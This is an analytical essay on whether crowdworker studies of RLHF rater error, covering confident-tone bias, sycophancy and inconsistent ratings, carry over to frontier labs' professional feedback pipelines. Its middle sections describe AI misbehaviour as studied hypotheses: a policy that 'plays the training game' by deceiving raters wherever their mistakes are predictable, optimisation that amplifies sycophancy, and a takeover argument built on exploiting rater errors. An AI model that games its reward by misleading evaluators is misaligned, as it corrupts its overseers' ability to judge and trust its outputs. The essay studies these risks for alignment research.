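# Whether crowdworker studies of rater error transfer to frontier lab feedback pipelines

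## What does it mean for a finding about rater error to transfer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. These people, called raters, make mistakes. Academic researchers have measured those mistakes mostly among crowdworkers, who take paid tasks one at a time through an online platform such as Prolific and usually have no training in the subject they are judging. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), now also use professional raters, written grading criteria and AI judges, so people disagree about whether the academic findings still describe the feedback the labs train on. They disagree partly because "transfer" can mean several things.

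### From a rating to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect ratings, typically by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

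The usual reward model rests on a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Nothing in the procedure refers to whether A is true. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense; it only has to beat the alternative on the screen. (Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. They depend on the ratings just as much.)

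The rater can be a crowdworker, an expert contractor such as a physician or programmer working through a data company, or an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up. A language model can also grade in a person's place. The feedback pipeline consists of the raters, instructions, tools, AI judges and the rule for combining their verdicts. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models, and lists as an open question whether preferences given in a professional setting transfer to downstream users.

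A rating can only be an error relative to some standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers give raters. If raters stand in for the developers, an error is a departure from what the developers would have chosen. If raters provide evidence about some fact, an error is a rating that gets the fact wrong. If a representative group of raters has the authority to settle how the model should behave, it is not obvious that they can be wrong. The dispute about crowdworkers is mostly about matters of fact, such as whether a medical claim is true or a piece of code works, so "error" has a fairly clear meaning there, even if the right answer is hard to find.

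### Random and systematic error

Take 1,000 comparisons, each between a correct answer and an incorrect one, and suppose that raters choose the wrong answer in 200 of them.

If the 200 are a random draw (tired clicks, misread prompts), correct answers still win 800 times out of 1,000, so the signal is weaker but still favors them. More generally, if raters flip a share $\varepsilon$ of their choices at random, an answer that would otherwise win with probability $p$ wins with probability $p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$. This stays above one half whenever $p$ does, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A majority vote among five independent raters per comparison would cut the 200 mistakes to about 58.

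Now suppose the 200 mistakes fall on exactly the comparisons in which the wrong answer sounds more confident, and the two answers sound alike in the other 800. Raters are still right 80% of the time. But "prefer the correct answer" fits only 800 of their choices, while "prefer the more confident answer, and go by correctness if the tone is the same" fits all 1,000. A reward model that learns the better-fitting rule gives confidence more weight than truth, and a policy trained on its scores learns to sound confident. A majority vote among five raters doesn't fix this if all five respond to the same tone, and it can make the labels worse. If each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the wrong answer on each of those 200 comparisons, single ratings produce 140 wrong labels and majority votes produce about 167.

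Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the general point. Independent errors that centre on the true preference act like extra noise and fade as the dataset grows, whereas errors with a persistent lean can survive averaging even when every rater works alone. (The lean that interests them, from raters' distress during long annotation work, is so far a hypothesis.)

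Experiments with artificial mistakes show that training can still work when many labels are randomly wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The learning trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though the fit was slightly looser and more comparisons were probably needed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, after random noise had corrupted a quarter of its training labels, and 0.757 after noise had corrupted half. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

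The results in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) are less reassuring. Wu randomly flipped labels in a public set of human comparisons and trained two reward models on the result. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were flipped; for the larger, it took about 33%. Accuracy, the figure developers normally watch, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped. Flipping the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. Real raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so tolerance estimates based on uniformly random flips are probably too high.

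Some systematic errors are harmless, though. If a rater scores every answer one point too high, the error has no effect, because only differences between scores enter the formula. Similarly, *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that performance was almost unchanged under a systematic shift in how raters used the grading scale. Errors do harm when they correlate with a feature of the answer that the policy can change, such as its tone.

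### Does training learn the mistakes?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues in item 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best model of what people will approve of includes their errors. A system that learns faithfully from feedback learns that model, and a powerful system that maximises the resulting score will seek out the cases where people approve of the wrong thing. Yudkowsky concludes that this kills the people giving the feedback. The item is an argument from first principles and cites no experiment.

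In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), an AI optimist asks a pessimist why biased ratings should cause anything worse than a small loss of performance, given that neural networks learn well from data full of wrong labels. The evidence for that premise is solid. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still got more than 90% of a clean test set right. Performance also mostly held when they skewed the errors toward particular wrong digits. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that if errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, whenever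 the error rate is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

This is a good answer to worries about random error but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky's claim. In the digit experiment, the networks stayed accurate only while the correct label was the most common one for each digit, by at least a small margin. With ten digits, 11 correct labels out of 101 are enough. A comparison has only two outcomes ($K = 2$), so more than half the labels must be correct. This requirement applies to each recognisable kind of case, whatever the overall average. In the second version of the 1,000 comparisons, raters were right 80% of the time overall but never when the wrong answer sounded more confident. The digit results predict that a network will learn the wrong label for those cases, because most raters gave it.

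The optimist has a better argument than the digit experiment. A language model reads an enormous amount of text before any rater judges its output, and "true" may be an easier pattern for it to learn than "sounds true to a hurried rater". If so, it could generalise from the 800 good labels and treat the 200 bad ones as exceptions. A pessimist can answer that the same text contains a great deal about how people misjudge things. Davis's optimist says the outcome depends on empirical facts about how deep learning works, which seems right, and neither the digit experiment nor item 20 settles the question.

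### Where the verdict and the truth part

Rater error matters for alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, because it can reward a model for aiming at the rater's preference instead of the right answer. Suppose that, on the 1,000 prompts, one policy aims at the right answer and another aims at whatever the rater will prefer. On 800 prompts they give the same output and earn the same reward. On the 200 where a confident falsehood would win, the reward goes to the second policy. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* built a takeover scenario on this difference. Cotra argued that because people misjudge things systematically, deceit will earn more reward than honesty in many situations. The resulting behaviour, which Cotra called "playing the training game" and others call training-gaming, is to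 produce whatever output will earn reward, for the sake of the reward or of what follows from it, rather than doing the task as intended.

The argument needs the policy to be able to predict the rater's mistake. If the 200 errors are random, a policy that aims at the rating cannot tell which prompts they will fall on, and its best bet every time is the right answer, which wins 80% of the time. Giving a wrong answer on purpose pays only where the rater, given everything the policy can detect, is more likely than not to prefer it. This is the same one half as in the label-noise results. (If raters give graded scores instead of choosing between two answers, the threshold changes, but the need for prediction does not.)

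A reward gap of this kind does not show what goes on inside the model. The policy might have learned a habit of sounding sure, without any aim involving a rater. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among motivations according to how much reward their behaviour earns, and different motivations can earn the same amount. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of related motives plausible. Even a habit with no such motive behind it is a problem. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived when such a habit appears for one rater error, a preference for answers that agree with the user. Under light optimisation, a policy endorses more of its users' false beliefs if, on average, the reward model scores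 the endorsing answers above the correcting ones. Their proof does not require the model to intend this, because optimisation amplifies the bias already in the ratings.

### Existence, direction and size

Suppose a study finds that crowdworkers choose a confident wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. Someone who says that this finding transfers to a lab's physicians could mean any of the following:

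- Tone sometimes misleads physicians too. The error exists.
- Tone misleads them towards the more confident answer. The direction is the same. (It might not be: long experience could make a physician distrust an answer that sounds too sure, and mark down a correct one.)
- Tone misleads them about as often, in something like 20% of comparisons and not 2%. The size is the same.

It is easy to believe that the error exists somewhere in a large professional workforce, but very little follows from that. The direction of the error matters more, because it determines what a policy learns to do. Its size is the least likely to transfer, since it depends on how hard the questions were, how much time raters had and what they could look up, so a percentage measured on Prolific shouldn't be applied to specialists. But showing that the size does not transfer proves less than it seems to, because the overall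 error rate can fall a long way while raters are still wrong nearly every time in some narrow kind of case.

The causes of rater error give some reason to expect that some errors will transfer more readily than others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases as causes. Hiring experts plausibly closes many knowledge gaps, and more time or an AI assistant eases limits on resources, but expertise such as a medical degree doesn't obviously remove cognitive biases. Lambert similarly considers a preference for long or heavily formatted answers easier to detect and mitigate than a preference for flattery, which comes from human tastes that labs often would not think to cover in their instructions to raters.

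The labs' changes may have reduced systematic error overall, or they may have removed only the errors that are easy to see. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two hypotheses. In the example of the 200 confident falsehoods, two different improvements to the pipeline could each cut the mistakes to 40, raising accuracy to 96%. In the first, raters check everything more carefully, and each of the 200 comparisons goes wrong only one time in five. The right answer is then more likely to be preferred on every prompt, so a policy optimised for ratings gains nothing over one optimised for truth. In the second, raters look up whatever they can, which fixes 160 comparisons completely, but they still choose the confident falsehood in the 40 they cannot check. A policy that can recognise those 40 still gets a higher rating by misleading the rater.

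The lab's own quality checks may not reveal this. Many of them measure how often raters agree, and as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, such checks don't detect a bias that raters share. Deciding between the hypotheses requires counting errors by kind of case, using reference labels (the answers treated as correct when measuring accuracy) that are better than the raters' own judgments.

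## What did the crowdworker studies find, and under what conditions?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers on Prolific judge the same model outputs, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group checked the outputs for harmful content, bad grammar, claims to have abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, ignored formatting requirements, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misstatements of the request, and self-contradiction. The other group scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

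Putting the two sets of judgments together shows which errors cost an output points. Refusal cost the most. Factual mistakes and misstatements of the request also lowered the score, but by much less, so a policy trained on these scores would lose more by declining to answer than by answering wrongly. (Four of the ten types had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of outputs.)

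### Confident text and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone of the outputs without telling the raters. A hidden instruction asked the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or else cautiously and uncertainly. Another pair of instructions asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for technical language. Crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 outputs, and the authors labelled a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs that each side marked as factually wrong:

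| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer outputs as wrong than the authors did under every instruction. That alone might do little harm, since only differences between answers matter in training. But the crowdworkers also got the order wrong. Assertive outputs were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error by the authors' count, but less than a third as likely by the crowdworkers'. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' factuality labels would learn to score confident text as more accurate.

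The authors' error rates come from 300 labels over five conditions, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is roughly 14 outputs and 12.5% is about 6. That is too few to be sure that assertive text contained more errors. The authors suggest that it might have because cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. The evidence is stronger that the gap between the two columns widens, from 5 points for cautious text to 22 for assertive text. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

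Simple carelessness doesn't explain the result. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they may not have been checking the facts. Error checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 per pair of outputs and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes a pair. In that time a rater had to read the prompt (sometimes a whole news article) and two responses, check both for seven kinds of error, and score them. Three minutes is enough to notice that an answer is about the wrong topic, but verifying the steps of a recipe takes longer.

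Raters also marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't change whether it is true, and the instructions asked raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of each particular error. If so, a confident tone could also affect these judgments by improving the overall impression.

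Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence than the error counts, because good answers may simply tend to sound confident. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower scores for reasons other than tone. When the hidden instruction made outputs more assertive than usual, the scores rose only slightly.

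The outputs came from MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, two sizes of Cohere's Command and Llama 2 13B, all 2023 systems, so their 20% error rate is not evidence about current models. The findings about human raters are less dated, though later work supports only part of them. *Averaging Bias*, a study of how people judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, examined summaries that people had labelled faithful even though five AI judges all flagged at least one sentence. Manual review (*Averaging Bias*, 2026) confirmed that many of the human labels were wrong because the summaries contained invented content, swapped names or overstated claims.

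The reviewers looked at most at 25 of these summaries per dataset, and nobody varied the tone. *Averaging Bias* therefore supports the finding that raters accept text that contains errors, but not the finding that a confident tone hides those errors.

The 97% figure does not hold for crowdworkers in general. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) filtered its participants, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check, but only 24% passed, even though the check was designed to be simple and visible. It concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgment. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), in which crowdworkers marked the exact words that were wrong, also found that quality varied even after a qualification task. Some crowdworker data is therefore worse than that of Hosking and colleagues because of inattention, which they ruled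 out in their own data.

### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. For their experiment with human raters, they collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brain. In each comparison, a user states the misconception, one answer corrects it and explains why it is wrong, and the other argues that the user is right. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgments.

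The study's design favoured the sycophantic answers over the corrections. A model wrote the sycophantic answers under instructions to deceive people subtly, and the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a reward model. The same model wrote the corrections, without that selection. Raters saw the prompt and the two answers and said which was better, with almost no instructions. The researchers told them not to check facts with outside sources, because the experiment was meant to mimic people supervising a model in a field where they are not experts.

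Crowdworkers still tended to prefer the truthful answer, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The size of the drop is difficult to determine because the paper plots the human rates by difficulty but doesn't give the figures in the text. The two percentages it does give in this part are for the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, not for crowdworkers. That model preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, and to a reasoned correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

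The researchers counted a misconception as harder if Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true, and sorted the misconceptions into eight levels on that basis. For 76% of them the probability was below 1%, so about six of the eight levels differ only in how far below 1% it fell. The top level holds the claims that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and a claim that a capable model rates as likely is sometimes correct. That level includes "probability density at a given point can never exceed one", which is false and misleads many people, but also "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which is at least arguable. Some of the apparent decline in human accuracy may therefore come from faulty reference labels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be factual, and call the dataset a proof of concept.

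This experiment tests whether people can tell a persuasive case for a falsehood from a case for the truth, so it is closely related to the assertiveness result. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the responses were not flattering them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that raters like being agreed with. The paper's evidence that raters reward agreement as such comes from a separate analysis of Anthropic's existing preference data.

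The raters were not allowed to fact-check, and a quick search would have corrected most of these misconceptions, so a lab that lets its raters look things up has removed the condition that produced the errors. But the ban also simulates questions on which looking things up doesn't help, and every rater, including an expert, faces some of those. The experiment gives some reason to worry about such questions but doesn't show how common they are.

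### Raters who contradict themselves

Both 2023 experiments assume that raters have a judgment to report, even if it is mistaken. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite sixty years of survey research, which found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that wording can determine the answer. They looked for the same effects in two existing datasets.

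In the first dataset, PRISM, 1,500 crowdworkers talked with 21 models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (a fifth), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored a "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

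The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of such pairs. That figure is probably far too high. An appendix gives the rate as 55% of about 44,000 pairs. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, each opening with up to four answers from different models to the same prompt, and pairing those answers would give nearly the same number of pairs. If the pairs come from there, a 15-point gap shows only that the rater liked one model's answer better than another's, not that the rater was inconsistent.

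The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 US crowdworkers rated how harmful it would be for an AI to help with each of 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

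Two of the three pairs show the difference between random and systematic error rather well. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the average score moved by only 1.1, because the swings cancelled out. In the reactor pair, 24% moved by that much and the average fell by 14.9 points. More ratings would fix the first problem but not the second. (The reactor requests are not quite identical, though. One mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other does not, and a careful rater might count that against it.)

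In a simulation in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, with five raters per request, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the majority harm label for 17 of 150 requests (11%). Keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The paper's headline figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the label for 18.6% of requests, seems to add the two counts together, though such filtering produces only the first.

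The way Li and colleagues identify inconsistent raters also has a problem. They group requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and call a rater inconsistent if that person's scores vary a lot within a theme, relative to the person's scores in general. But they deliberately wrote requests that range from benign to plainly harmful, so a rater who gives 20 to a mild privacy question and 80 to an alarming one is responding to a difference between the requests. The raters they classed as consistent scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, which they interpret as a sign that unstable judgment leans towards permissiveness. The difference could equally arise because people who call most things in a theme harmful have less room to vary.

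The evidence that raters' judgments are unstable is good, but the evidence that they shift in a particular direction is weak, and none of it concerns errors of fact. Nobody knows the correct harm score for these requests, so a changed label isn't necessarily a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better than another. They also found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so labs would not remove it through simple screening when hiring raters.

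### What people say they value and what they reward

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM to compare what participants said they valued in an answer with how they later rated answers. Before talking to any model, participants had rated the importance of various attributes from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7 and being helpful averaged 89.6, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. The comparison used 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of the participants.

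Length was the strongest predictor of a rating, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher, holding other features and the model constant. Per standard deviation, relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and the language of refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.14. Hosking and colleagues had found a similar preference for longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

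Participants who said an attribute mattered more to them did not give detectably more weight to the text feature meant to capture it (an average of 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25). But those features were crude. The one for "factual and informative", for example, counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who cared more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as factual. The data therefore don't support the simple conclusion that people claim to want facts but actually reward length.

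Length seems to affect ratings through raters' impressions of the answers. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of names and numbers made hardly any difference. The simplest interpretation is that raters sincerely try to reward accuracy but judge it partly by features that have little to do with it. Telling such raters that accuracy matters would not help much, since they already think so.

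Asking participants to explain their choices might not expose the problem either. The reasons they gave closely tracked their perceptions of the answer (a standardised association of 0.55) but barely tracked its length (0.045). Concrete feedback was more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

It is unclear whether any of this is rater error, because nobody checked whether the answers were true. The PRISM team had told the models to use 50 words or fewer, and the median answer was 57 words. Among answers this short, a longer one may well be more informative, and preferring it may be sensible. A preference for 70 words over 40 is weak evidence of how people would treat a padded answer of 2,000 words.

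### The conditions side by side

The 2026 papers both rely on older data from PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in November and December 2023. The follow-up *PRISM-X* (2026) describes PRISM's 21 models as the frontier of 2023. The newer ratings come from PluriHarms, in which people rated users' requests without seeing any model output, and from a supplementary survey of 15 people that Ghafouri and colleagues ran.

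None of the studies gave raters both permission to check facts and enough time to do it. Hosking and colleagues allowed checking but paid for less than three minutes, and Sharma and colleagues forbade it. These conditions may explain much of the error, which is a fair reason for optimism about lab pipelines. Hosking and colleagues expected that a pool of trained and properly rewarded raters could reduce the problem at least somewhat. But the crowdworkers judged short texts on everyday subjects, and an ordinary person with a search engine and ten minutes could have caught most of the errors they missed. A physician or programmer who rates long technical outputs has better tools but a harder task, so better conditions do not by themselves imply fewer errors.

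The times below are estimates based on pay rates or total session length. Sessions for the last two datasets also included questionnaires, so the actual time per item was shorter than estimated.

| Study | Raters | Time per item | Looking things up | Instructions | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific crowdworkers, native English speakers | Under 3 minutes per pair for error checks; under 1.5 for quality scores | Encouraged for error checks | Definitions of each error type; quality scorers used their own criteria | MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, Command 6B and 52B, Llama 2 13B |
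| Sharma and colleagues | Crowdworkers who had passed two screenings | Not reported | Forbidden | Choose the better answer | Arguments for and against misconceptions, from a version of Claude 1.3 |
| Kirk and colleagues (reused by Ghafouri and by Chen) | 1,500 Prolific crowdworkers | About 1.5 minutes per answer | No fact-checking step | No guidelines on what makes an answer good | 21 models of late 2023, asked for 50 words or fewer |
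| Li and colleagues (reused by Ghafouri) | 100 Prolific crowdworkers in the United States | Under 30 seconds per request | No fact-checking step | Own values, with one example for each end of the scale | Users' requests, no model outputs |

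## How do frontier labs collect feedback, and how does that differ from the studies?

Two papers from 2022 describe early lab pipelines in some detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers Anthropic's own assistant. Both companies recruited raters through ordinary freelance and crowdwork platforms, so the difference between lab raters and those in academic studies was fairly small at the time.

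### The pipelines of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write answers to delicate prompts. It looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers' flags and rankings, though it applied the cutoff loosely. The people it hired got training, detailed written instructions and a chat room where they could ask questions. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree.

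These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The unscreened group's higher figure is another reason not to treat agreement among raters as accuracy. The 75% cutoff gives only a rough floor for how often the screened contractors agreed with the researchers at the time of hiring.

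The instructions probably mattered more than how the contractors were selected, since a contractor with a doctorate would have had the same instructions. While the contractors labelled training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluation, explaining that it really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. So a contractor labelling training data was doing the job correctly by ranking a useful answer with a false detail above a careful but useless one. Under Coyne's distinction, that ranking is an error only if the rater's role is to supply evidence about facts.

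Anthropic recruited most of its raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks, and the rest on Upwork. At one point roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep based on how well people wrote rather than how well they rated. They mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which they could have checked by clicking.

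When Anthropic's researchers rated about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The crowdworkers may have been wrong less than 37% of the time, because some disagreements could have come from the researchers' mistakes. If each group were right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would also agree about 63% of the time. The researchers called the agreement poor, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

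The reward model trained on these ratings did better than that figure suggests. It chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while another research group had reported an average human score of 75%. One would expect this if much of the crowdworkers' disagreement was random and training averaged it out.

But three of the reward model's mistakes stood out because it was so confident in them. In each, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the question was how a US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know. In the other, it claims to have searched Google and explains that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the real number is 270). The reward model strongly preferred the second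 answer. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer by hand, and the reward model had only been trained on text from models, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the failure. Three cases are also too few to establish a rate. Still, the error appeared in a lab's own reward model, and it is much the same error that Hosking and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues later looked for among crowdworkers.

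Some lab projects of that period already took much more care. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions with citations from the web, OpenAI gave contractors a 17-page manual and required them to pass a trial. The contractors then spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison.

### What the labs disclose now

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies the models' release, has one paragraph on raters, headed "Crowd workers". Anthropic states that it works with data platforms whose workers choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. The rest of the paragraph covers fair pay and safe working conditions. Anthropic used nearly the same words in its June card for the previous models. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences in the training section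 of the next card either.

Choosing the better of several outputs, the task in most of the academic studies, is still part of how Anthropic trains its models. In that paragraph, Anthropic doesn't give the number of workers, their qualifications, the time they spend or the instructions they follow. The phrase "crowd workers" could cover a student on Mechanical Turk or a cardiologist hired through a data company. People's choices are also only one source of reward, since the card includes a review of how the model behaved in automated training environments, and Anthropic also trains Claude towards a written constitution. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

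OpenAI's most recent disclosure of this kind is its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. Under "other sources of data", OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve the model, and that "experienced professionals" helped create data representing real-world knowledge work. The professionals might have written tasks, written ideal answers, graded outputs or done all of these. OpenAI also used its own and other companies' models to generate training examples for instruction following, coding, safety and other purposes, and it may use people's conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings. OpenAI doesn't say how many raters it used or estimate how much of the feedback comes from people. The form has no questions about either, although it does have questions about how many images and hours of video went into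 training.

Some information about Google and Meta comes from workers and journalists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union Communications Workers of America, quotes a search quality rater who works on Google products. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says that contractors from the expert data platforms train the models of companies including Meta and OpenAI. We can't tell from these accounts what share of Google's or Meta's training reward depends on such work.

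Coyne surveyed landmark papers on training from feedback and found that in these, too, developers often explain only partly, or not at all, why they chose their raters, worded the instructions or checked the ratings as they did.

Even a published percentage of scores given by people would be hard to interpret. A few thousand human comparisons can train a reward model that then scores millions of outputs. A lawyer who writes a rubric may never rate an output, but the lawyer's judgment affects every score an AI judge assigns using that rubric. A lab could truthfully report that people gave 1% of the scores while human error influenced nearly all of them. It would be more useful to know who decided what counts as a good answer and what that person could check.

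### The expert data trade

The fullest account of the people who now do this work is 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an investigation on the Chinese news site Phoenix that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. According to the investigation, people in the industry began to worry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs and the model can learn by trial and error. There is no equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore started paying professionals to write down in detail what a good piece of work has to contain.

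Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI find these professionals and sell the resulting data. Mercor, which has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. Bianet reports hourly rates of $150 and higher. The companies' figures describe credentials and volume, which are weak evidence of how often the raters are right.

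One worker in the 凤凰网 investigation, referred to as Katya, was a journalist and then a content marketer before she lost her work to ChatGPT. She joined Mercor after seeing an advertisement for copywriting that paid at least $45 an hour. On her first project, several hundred people wrote requests that a user might send to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric listing in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Other people grade the rubrics, use them to grade a chatbot's answers, or write out the reasoning that leads to an ideal answer. Some projects accept only requests that the current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". In others, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out a fictional company and produce a hundred or more documents, which a second team uses to build harder tasks.

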